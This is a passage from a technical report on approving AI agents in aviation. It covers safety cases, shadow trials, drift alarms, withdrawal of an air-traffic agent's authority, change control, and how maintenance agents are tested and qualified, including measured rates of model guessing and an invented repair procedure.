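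Feakins and colleagues reply that "paper safety" results from doing the work badly. In a proper safety case, engineers start at the beginning of development, record how each risk changed the design, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. They add that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's alternative is closer to the established method than he thinks.

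This reply describes good practice correctly, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it. The Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a living document. Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and this defence, so he has a stake in the method. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would start from what could go wrong, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

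A regulator can test whether a safety case is more than paperwork. One sign is how many design changes it led to. If an applicant has written 200 claims and never found one to be false, the engineers probably didn't check them thoroughly. The regulator could also plant ten errors in a copy of the case and see how many the applicant's independent reviewers find.

In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) notes that DO-178C developers define during development what evidence will be sufficient, and that an approval holds only for the context in which the applicant earned it. Zietsman accepts that complete traceability breaks down for AI systems, but argues that developers can still apply these requirements to the documents that govern these systems, such as a language model's standing instructions, or prompt. Such a document should define success, explain how someone will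 check the output, and state when its authority expires.

Deciding before testing which results would defeat a goal guards well against confirmation bias. If the applicant and the regulator agree in March that two conflicting clearances in 6,000 tests would defeat Goal 2, the applicant can't decide in September that two is acceptable.

Zietsman scored 34 documents of this kind and found that none stated a condition under which it would expire. The sample is small and Zietsman designed the scoring system, as the paper acknowledges, though a count of zero doesn't depend much on how strict the scoring is. The larger limitation is that a complete document can still be wrong, and a model could misread a pilot's message even if its prompt met every requirement on the list. Zietsman concedes that a document can't control a system whose behaviour varies, and claims only that a stated expiry condition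 gives people a reason to look again.

The collision-avoidance networks for drones show why assumptions need expiry conditions too. Engineers can prove that a network matches its table of right answers, but the table assumes perfect sensors and limits on how other aircraft manoeuvre. Zietsman points out that if those assumptions fail, so does the safety argument, even though the network still matches the table. For the sector agent, one such assumption is that no instruction reaches a crew through a channel the gate doesn't cover, which could become false when a technician installs a new radio.

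### Credit for making operations safer

Safety assessment has traditionally counted the harm a system does when it fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. In Issue 03, EASA proposes to change this by reducing the required assurance level by one for AI with a demonstrated *net safety benefit*. According to mefby, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum level, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

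A reduction from SWAL 2 to SWAL 3 would matter a great deal for the sector agent's network, because EASA's initial cap excludes learned components at SWAL 2. It is unclear whether EASA would let an applicant use the credit to meet the cap.

The argument for the credit is that keeping a useful system out of service also causes deaths. EASA told aviation authorities in September that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. A tool that spots conflicts controllers miss, and does nothing when it fails, could save lives even with less development evidence than usual.

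The main objection is that the applicant could provide less evidence because of a benefit that only good evidence can establish. Suppose controllers in a group of sectors have 20 losses of separation a year. The applicant estimates that the agent would prevent eight of them and cause two new ones, which leaves 14. But the weaker evidence required at a lower assurance level might not rule out ten new ones. The total could then be 22, with no benefit to justify the lower level.

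EASA also says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It could argue that the credit is consistent with this because it keeps the overall level of safety and changes only the evidence. Pilots may not accept that argument, because their associations had already asked for AI to meet the same certification standards as other aircraft systems, according to African Pilot (2026).

The credit is easiest to defend if the applicant measures the benefit in real operations first, and if a failure leaves people no worse off than they are today. The conflict-spotting tool might qualify if controllers keep checking as carefully as before. Credit for the sector agent would be much harder to defend, because the agent can create conflicts that wouldn't otherwise exist.

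### Trials in which the agent doesn't act

An applicant can gather operational evidence before giving the agent any authority. In what EASA calls shadow operations, the agent receives live data and records the clearances it would send, but nobody acts on them. The trial exposes the agent to real radar faults, odd messages and traffic that the simulator's designers did not anticipate. In a quiet sector, it may also show that half the traffic falls outside the declared domain.

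Such a trial can't prove a very low failure rate. If the agent proposes nothing unsafe in 3,000 hours, the rate is probably below one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take 300,000 hours without an unsafe proposal. That is 34 years of continuous operation in one sector, or about 13 months in all 32 basic sectors of the London centre. Combining the sectors would require evidence from one to be valid for the others, and the agent could not change during the trial.

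The traffic also follows the controller's decisions. If the agent would have told an aircraft to climb but the controller turns it instead, the agent's next proposal starts from the situation the controller created. This hides any mistakes that would build up over a series of the agent's own decisions. The applicant can partly fix this by copying the traffic into a simulator at each disagreement and letting the agent continue from there.

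A silent trial also does not show how controllers will supervise the agent. A cautious provider would next show controllers the agent's suggestions, then let it send clearances in light traffic with extra staff present, and finally move to normal operation. Each step needs its own criteria for when to proceed and when to go back.

### Records, drift and incidents

Besides a recording of what the controller saw, investigators will need the system to record each clearance's inputs, every tool call and result, the gate's decision, and the exact version of the weights, prompt and settings. The system should also save the language model's output, because running the model again may produce something different. The controller's screen and voice recordings need to use the same clock.

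Detailed records can also be misused. African Pilot reports that aviation professionals accept flight data monitoring on condition that the data stay confidential and are used only for safety. ECA and IFALPA worry that AI's demand for data will blur those limits. If a provider used the agent's logs to rank controllers by how often they overrode the agent, some would probably stop overriding it.

An agent's performance may get worse in service even if the agent stays the same, because the world around it changes, which is called *drift*. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. In a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expects continuous safety assessment in service for an AI-based traffic detection system.

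The climb network is easy to monitor, because radar soon shows how fast each aircraft really climbed. In testing, 1% of its predictions were wrong by more than 500 feet per minute. Suppose the provider checks one prediction from each of 2,000 flights a week. It should expect 20 errors, and if the flights are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4

The provider sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 33.3 errors a week, so 34 errors in a week trigger an investigation. With no drift, a false alarm would occur about once every seven or eight years. If the true error rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would go off in the first week about 85% of the time.

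Slower drift is harder to catch. If the error rate rose to 1.4%, the weekly chance of an alarm would be only about 15%, so the provider would wait nearly seven weeks on average for one. Adding up the excess errors over several weeks would help catch the drift sooner. A weekly count is too slow for a sudden heatwave, so the provider also needs daily checks. A problem with one aircraft type can be missed in the overall figure, so the provider should look at the larger groups separately.

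Monitoring the main network is harder, because a traffic situation has no single right clearance. The provider can track how often the gate blocks a proposal, how often controllers step in, and how often a later check finds that a clearance did not ensure separation even though the aircraft stayed apart. If the provider uses any of these data for retraining, it must guard against the feedback loop that misled the maintenance agent.

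Under EU law, a controller must report a serious occurrence, such as a loss of separation, within 72 hours, and the provider then has up to 72 hours to pass the report to the authorities. In those six days, an agent that sends 120 clearances an hour could send more than 17,000. Reporting helps other providers learn from the incident, but somebody has to restrict the agent long before the report arrives.

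A blocked proposal may never become a reportable incident, since nothing happened to any aircraft, but it is still valuable evidence. Suppose the safety case assumes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours and the gate blocks three in the first 500. If the assumption were correct, there would be about a 1.4% chance of three or more unsafe proposals in that time. The provider should tell the maker and the regulator, even though the gate worked.

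### Withdrawing the agent's authority

The provider should decide in advance who can restrict the agent, and on what grounds. An illustrative scheme follows.

| Trigger | Who or what acts | What the agent may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic leaves the domain, or radar data are too old | Gate and backup software | Nothing until a controller resets it |
| The controller no longer trusts it | Controller | Nothing in that sector |
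| Drift alarm, or a cluster of blocked proposals | Provider's duty manager, in the same shift | Suggest clearances |
| A fault that every copy may share | Provider and maker | Nothing in any sector |
| A central claim in the safety case turns out to be false | Regulator, if the provider hasn't already acted | Nothing until the regulator accepts a repair |

Having too few controllers may make these powers useless. Suppose the agent lets each controller supervise two sectors, so 16 controllers cover 32 sectors. If a shared fault forces the provider to withdraw every copy at once, the centre must either find 16 more controllers or cut traffic by about half. It can stop new departures fairly quickly, but aircraft already in the air will keep arriving. The safety case therefore needs a claim that the centre can cope without the agent, and the provider should rehearse working without it. Otherwise,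 managers will be reluctant to withdraw the agent.

### Changes that reopen the approval

A safety case applies to one version of a system in one setting, so the applicant has to work out which evidence is no longer valid after a change. No aviation rule yet fully covers this for learned components, and Christensen and colleagues note that Daedalean's two joint reports with EASA left changes after certification for later work. The table is therefore an inference from the evidence each part of the safety case depends on.

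| Change | Evidence in doubt | Likely work before use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New weights | Tests of the network and the whole agent | Repeat learning assurance from training onward, then the simulations |
| New wording in the prompt | Tests of the language model | Repeat message and conversation tests, then test the whole agent |
| New tool or permission | Hazard analysis, limits, gate | Find new unsafe actions, update the gate and test it |
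| Supplier updates a hosted model | Nearly everything about the language model | Treat it as a new model; keep the old version until tests finish |
| New airspace | Domain, simulator, human timings | Check data coverage, run local simulations and a new shadow trial |

Aircraft certification classes a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A company with the right approval can often handle a minor change itself, but a major one normally goes to the regulator. For an AI agent, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the change is minor or major. Retraining can alter a million weights and hardly affect any decision, while changing one word in a prompt could make the language model treat "unable to climb" as a request.

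DO-330, which sets the rules for software tools used in certification, offers a better test. Zietsman explains that the test is whether a change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the safety objectives it serves. If the tool stays the same but its surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant analyses the impact and requalifies whatever the change affects. If the same test applied to the sector agent, its provider would have to show that an approval still holds after a change such as a new radar feed.

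If every update needed a full review, a provider might keep a version with a known fault because replacing it would take so much time and work. Simulation takes only days on enough machines, but instructors' assessments, surprise takeovers and the regulator's own review take much longer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid some of this delay by approving a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Zietsman considers these plans the closest that any regulated sector comes to the expiry conditions he proposes.

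For the climb network, such a plan might allow retraining every three months on new radar data, provided the model type and domain stayed the same. Before entering service, each new version would have to make errors on no more than 1% of 100,000 climbs recorded since the last update, and do no worse than the approved version on any common aircraft type. Adding new airspace or a new tool would fall outside the plan and require the regulator's approval.

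Aviation already lets approved companies make some changes themselves, so the idea has some precedent. It also seems compatible with EASA's proposed ban on learning in service, because developers would still retrain offline. But developers should compare every version with the one the regulator originally approved. If the plan instead allowed each version to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, 20 updates could raise the error rate from 1% to 3%.

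A pre-agreed plan for changes works poorly for a hosted language model because the supplier decides what to change and may not tell the applicant, who therefore can't describe the changes in advance. The applicant could pay the supplier to keep one version available and plan a move to the next. But if the supplier retires the old version before the new one passes its tests, the sector agent has to work without a language model.

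## Working through the approval of a maintenance agent

Unlike the sector agent, most maintenance software gets no certificate of its own. An airline that wants to use an agent in its hangar has to fit it into the procedures of the people and organisations that do the maintenance.

### How aviation controls maintenance

An airliner's maintenance programme lists the inspections and replacements the aircraft needs and how often it needs them. In Europe, an airworthiness management organisation, usually part of the airline, tracks what is due and orders the work. An approved maintenance organisation then carries it out. Its mechanics must follow approved data, which means the manufacturer's maintenance manual and documents such as service bulletins and airworthiness directives.

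Before the aircraft flies again, somebody has to sign a certificate of release to service. The UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), a rule that Britain inherited from EU law, allows only authorised certifying staff to sign. They may do so only if they know of no non-compliance that endangers the flight and the organisation has verified that its people properly carried out all the maintenance ordered. According to EASA's *Part-145* FAQ, the person who releases an aircraft must also hold a maintenance licence. Staff record an aircraft's release in its technical log and a component's release on a separate form, according to *145.A.50 — Certification of maintenance*, a summary by the training company Sofema.

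The signature confirms only that mechanics did the ordered work properly, and the signer may have no reason to suspect that a task is missing. If an agent leaves out a necessary task, the aircraft can still fly with the fault even if everyone after the agent does their job correctly.

### Approval through the organisation

Ground systems that monitor aircraft health are not typically certified, according to *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* by the engineering consultant Rajamani. The regulator instead approves the maintenance organisation's *exposition*, the manual that describes how the organisation works. If an agent affects safety-related work, the exposition should include a procedure for using it. The procedure should state which aircraft types and manual revisions the agent covers, who may use it, what they must check, and what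 they do when it is unavailable.

EASA explains that a maintenance organisation may subcontract work only if it has an approved procedure for doing so and has added the subcontractor to its exposition. The work then falls under the organisation's own approval. A software supplier is not necessarily a subcontractor in this sense, but the maintenance organisation likewise cannot pass its responsibility to the supplier.

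This route lets companies put AI into use without waiting for EASA's new specifications, and several are doing so:

- Aer Lingus is deploying a planning platform called AISmartPlan, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*.
- Boeing introduced Dataliner, a maintenance platform built with Microsoft's AI tools, on 20 October 2026, as reported by Comoglio (2026), in *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft*. It connects fleet data that airlines hold in separate places.
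- GE Aerospace executives credit AI with cutting about five days from the time an engine spends in the shop, in The Pioneer's *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time* (2026).
- A product called webAI Frontline searches 34,000 pages of manuals on a tablet without an internet connection. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) gives the saving for an engine change, which used to take 16 hours of searching.

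The last two figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. They also measure time, not accuracy, and a fast search that misses a page could still leave a fault on the aircraft.

### One fault and three versions of the agent

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a set of maintenance tests for language models, includes a real case in which an aircraft's weather radar showed storms in clear air. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the next crew had the same problem. At the following stop, staff found burn marks where the antenna joins its drive unit, and mechanics replaced both. Four days after the first report, another crew complained that the radar was working poorly.

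Suppose an airline builds an agent to handle such faults. The agent reads fault messages and crew reports, searches the manuals, proposes a diagnosis and orders parts. The airline could use it in three ways.

| | Checked advice | Unchecked work plans | Deferral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent does | Suggests inspecting the antenna connection | Writes tonight's task list | Concludes that the repair can wait until Thursday |
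| What people do | An engineer diagnoses the fault from approved data, then compares | Mechanics follow the list, and a planner checks one list in ten | An engineer accepts the conclusion |
| Likely harm from a mistake | Lost time | A missing task | Flights with a fault that needed repair |
| Qualification under EASA's principle | Perhaps none | In proportion to the harm a missing task could do | In proportion to the harm the deferred fault could do |

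The last row applies the principle that EASA gave the Asia-Pacific authorities, under which a tool may be exempt from qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A full check covers every required step, including any missing from the output. An independent check can't rely on the agent's own search, because an engineer who reads only the pages the agent found won't discover any it missed.

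Ordering parts is easier to delegate than diagnosis. Ordering the wrong antenna wastes money but shouldn't endanger anyone if mechanics check the part number and release form before fitting it. The airline could let the agent place orders by itself, within limits on price and supplier, even if the agent's diagnosis needs a check before anyone acts on it.

### When the engineer's check adds protection

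Suppose the airline's aircraft develop 200 faults a year that could endanger a flight. An engineer working alone misses 10% of them, or 20. The agent misses 5%, or 10.

If the engineer diagnoses every fault separately and the two make unrelated mistakes, the engineer catches nine of the agent's ten misses and only one fault gets through. But the engineer may instead read the agent's answer, find it plausible and agree. If s is the share of the agent's misses that the engineer accepts this way, a is the agent's miss rate and e is the engineer's, the number of missed faults is:

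200 × a × (s + (1 − s) × e)

The table gives the result for this agent and for a worse one that misses 15%.

| Share of the agent's misses accepted without a separate diagnosis | Missed faults a year, agent misses 5% | Missed faults a year, agent misses 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 24.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 30 |

With the better agent, the airline misses fewer faults than the engineer alone would, even if the engineer agrees with everything. But an engineer who always agrees adds no protection, and the airline is then relying on an unverified tool, whatever is written in its procedure. If the engineer accepts more than about 63% of the worse agent's misses, the airline is better off without that agent. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the engineer could easily accept a large share of them.

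Even the top row is optimistic, because a wrong sensor reading could mislead both the engineer and the agent.

The airline can measure s with the inserted-mistakes test proposed for controllers, using old faults so that no real aircraft depends on the answer. The best way to reduce s is to have engineers write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. Doing so loses most of the time the agent saves, so the airline might skip this step for minor faults such as a broken reading light and require it only for engines, flight controls and landing gear.

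### Tests on manuals and fault diagnosis

An airline needs a credible figure for the agent's miss rate, but published tests supply only parts of it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, August 2026) tested a search system on the 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a small private aircraft. A language model wrote the 400 test questions from the manual, and researchers and licensed technicians reviewed them.

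The system ranked the right page first for 69% of the questions and put it in the top five for 93%. It did worse on diagrams, where the figures were 47% and 84%. Real questions may be harder, since mechanics don't always use the manual's words. Manufacturers may use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer".

A success rate of 93% is also less useful when a job needs many sections of the manual. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which work on one electrical connector in an Airbus A320's brake system required 62 sections. If the system had an independent 93.4% chance of finding each section, it would find all 62 about 1.4% of the time.

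The researchers then gave the top five pages to a language model, GPT-4.1, and asked it to answer the questions. One question was how to remove a radio antenna. The search had missed the page with the procedure but found the diagram on the next page, and the model made up a plausible procedure from the drawing. It left out the first step of the real procedure, which is to switch off the aircraft's master switch.

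Ha and colleagues scored the answers by how closely their meaning matched the correct ones, and the average was 87%. That score is a poor guide to safety, since an answer that gave exactly the right torque for a pipe fitting also scored 87%, apparently because it was wordier than the reference answer. The researchers didn't time technicians at work, so the time saved in practice is still unmeasured.

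Zhang and colleagues tested diagnosis as well as knowledge. The best model they tried in mid-2025 answered 69% of 7,969 multiple-choice questions correctly. European candidates for a maintenance licence need 75% in their multiple-choice exams, though on different questions. Results varied by aircraft. The best model reached 82% on the A320's mechanical systems, while none got above 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. An airline should therefore test an agent separately on each aircraft type it flies.

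The test closest to the agent's job used 50 fault trees built from real Boeing 737 and A320 cases. Each model received the troubleshooting history and had to name the next likely causes. The best model scored 58%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 36%. With 50 cases, chance could move the best score by about 14 points either way. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

Another test shows why a baseline matters. Models had to decide whether a fault description matched an entry in the fault manual, and the best was right 87% of the time. But the dataset contains three false matches for every true one, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 75%, higher than eight of the 13 models.

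To test models that predict when a part will fail, researchers often use C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail, whereas airlines try to remove real engines well before that point. Researchers usually measure the average size of the error, which treats early and late predictions much alike. A model that always predicts failure 15 flights too early wastes some of each part's life, while one that is always 15 flights late has the same average error but lets every part fail in service. Rajamani considers findings from dismantled parts the most direct way to validate such a system. The airline also needs these findings for retraining, because of the feedback loop that removed parts create.

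### An agent that has to say it can't tell

When the right page is missing, the agent should say so. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often language models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. Its figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The last column below applies them to 1,000 searches of a manual, assuming the right page is missing from 66 of them, as in the Cessna test.

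| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed | Guesses per 1,000 searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3 |

The choice of model could therefore change the number of invented answers more than tenfold, and the strongest model overall may not be the safest choice. The rate can't be the only criterion, though, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. The firm's test also measures recall from memory, whereas a maintenance agent works from search results. A page that is nearly right may lead it to guess more often, as the antenna diagram seems to have done.

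To test whether a maintenance agent guesses when it can't find an answer, an airline can remove the page with the answer from the search index and then ask the question. If the agent reports in each of 300 trials that it can't find the answer, its guessing rate on similar questions is probably below 1%.

For learned components that need more assurance, EASA wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output and monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level. The indication should come from measurements or a calculation of uncertainty, so a language model's statement that it is "fairly sure" wouldn't be enough. The airline should check that answers marked 90% confident are right about 90% of the time.

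Ordinary software can also require the agent to quote a manual page for each step, then check that the quoted words appear on that page. This catches invented steps but not omitted ones. Showing the mechanic the complete original page is safer than showing a summary, because the mechanic can then see the instruction about the master switch even if the agent left it out.

### Unchecked work plans and tool qualification

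If the agent writes 60 work plans a night and planners check six, nobody has verified the other 54, so the airline should qualify the agent. The most developed model for this is DO-330, the standard for software tools, which avionics developers use together with DO-178C. A developer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5, depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the design assurance level (DAL) of the software being developed.

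| What the tool could do | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also drop other checks because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool has to do and tests it where it will be used. From TQL-4 upward, the tool's developer also has to supply development records. An airline that rents a language model could probably meet the TQL-5 requirements but not obtain those records.

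The table doesn't apply directly to maintenance because work plans have no DAL. The airline and its regulator would have to agree on an equivalent based on the harm a missing task could cause. A planning agent most resembles a tool in the top row, because mechanics act directly on what it writes. If a missing task could cause a major failure condition, the nearest equivalent is TQL-3, which a rented model can't meet.

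Testing alone leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the agent omitted no safety-related task from 3,000 past plans, it probably omits one from fewer than 0.1% of plans. At 60 plans a night, that could still be as many as 22 incomplete plans a year.

Reducing how much the airline relies on the agent is more practical. Conventional software can check each plan against the list of scheduled tasks due and reject any plan that omits one. Engineers then need to check only the tasks that arise from new faults, such as the burnt antenna connection. If they do so independently of the agent, the whole output has a verifier again, and the agent may not need qualification.

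Standards for AI tools are still in preparation. A June presentation from ELISA (2026), an open-source safety project, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools. The presentation also gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ARP6983/ED-324. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* treats trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. Until the standards are published, an airline has to agree on a method with its regulator.

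### Maintenance credit for monitoring instead of inspecting

Deferral has its own rules because the agent's conclusion replaces a repair or inspection. *Maintenance credit* is permission to change scheduled maintenance because a monitoring system does part of the job. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) describes how an American operator can get it. The guidance is voluntary, but the credit requires FAA authorisation, and the operator should give notice at least 90 days before using the credit.

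| What the FAA expects | What it means for the agent |
| --- | --- |
| The monitoring system has a design approval for credit | The airline can't earn credit just by adding its own agent |
| Ground equipment is as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the system | A rented language model may be the weakest link |
| A certificated person decides whether the aircraft is airworthy | The agent can't make the decision |
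| The operator accounts for missing data | The agent must report a gap and not fill it with a guess; mechanics may have to inspect by hand |
| Monitoring never replaces a required inspection item, a check that the rules reserve for an authorised inspector | These inspections are off limits |

The same limits apply when the agent helps postpone a repair under the minimum equipment list, which states which equipment an aircraft may fly without and under what conditions. The agent could look up the entry for a weather radar and list the conditions. But if the agent's reading of the data is the only basis for deciding that the aircraft is fit to fly, the operator needs credit for the system.

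An agent that adds maintenance work is much easier to approve than one that removes it. In one of the FAA's examples, an operator replaces a brake with 5% of its wear life left instead of waiting for the manufacturer's alert at 2%. The operator needs no authorisation for extra tasks of its own that do not affect airworthiness. An agent that only recommends earlier replacements could cost the operator a lot of money if it is wrong, but it never reduces the safety margin.

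Lengthening an inspection interval takes more evidence. Rajamani gives the example of magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from an engine's oil, which are a sign that a bearing is wearing out. Mechanics inspect the plugs every 100 flight hours. If the engine also has a sensor that counts particles continuously, the manufacturer may extend the interval to 500 hours. The industry's method for designing maintenance programmes now includes a step for deciding whether monitoring can replace a traditional task, wholly or in part, but the manufacturer has to carry out that analysis.

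To see how good the sensor would have to be, suppose a damaged bearing sheds metal for 200 hours before it fails, and each inspection catches the damage 90% of the time. With inspections every 100 hours, mechanics get two chances and miss both 1% of the time. With inspections every 500 hours, only 40% of damaged bearings get an inspection in time, so inspections alone would miss 64%. To bring the overall miss rate back to 1%, the sensor and the software that reads it could miss no more than about 1.6% of damaged bearings, even if their mistakes are unrelated to the mechanics'.

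To show that with 95% confidence, the applicant needs about 190 damaged bearings, and the system must have detected all of them. A single airline is unlikely to have that many, so the manufacturer would have to combine data from many operators or damage bearings deliberately on a test rig. SAE International's *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) applies to the whole chain, on board and on the ground, and matches the chain's integrity to the consequences of a failure for the aircraft. If the agent reads the sensor's data and decides whether to raise the alarm, its mistakes count towards the 1.6%. An airline can avoid this by having conventional software raise the alarm at a fixed particle count and using the agent only to find the right manual pages and draft the work order.
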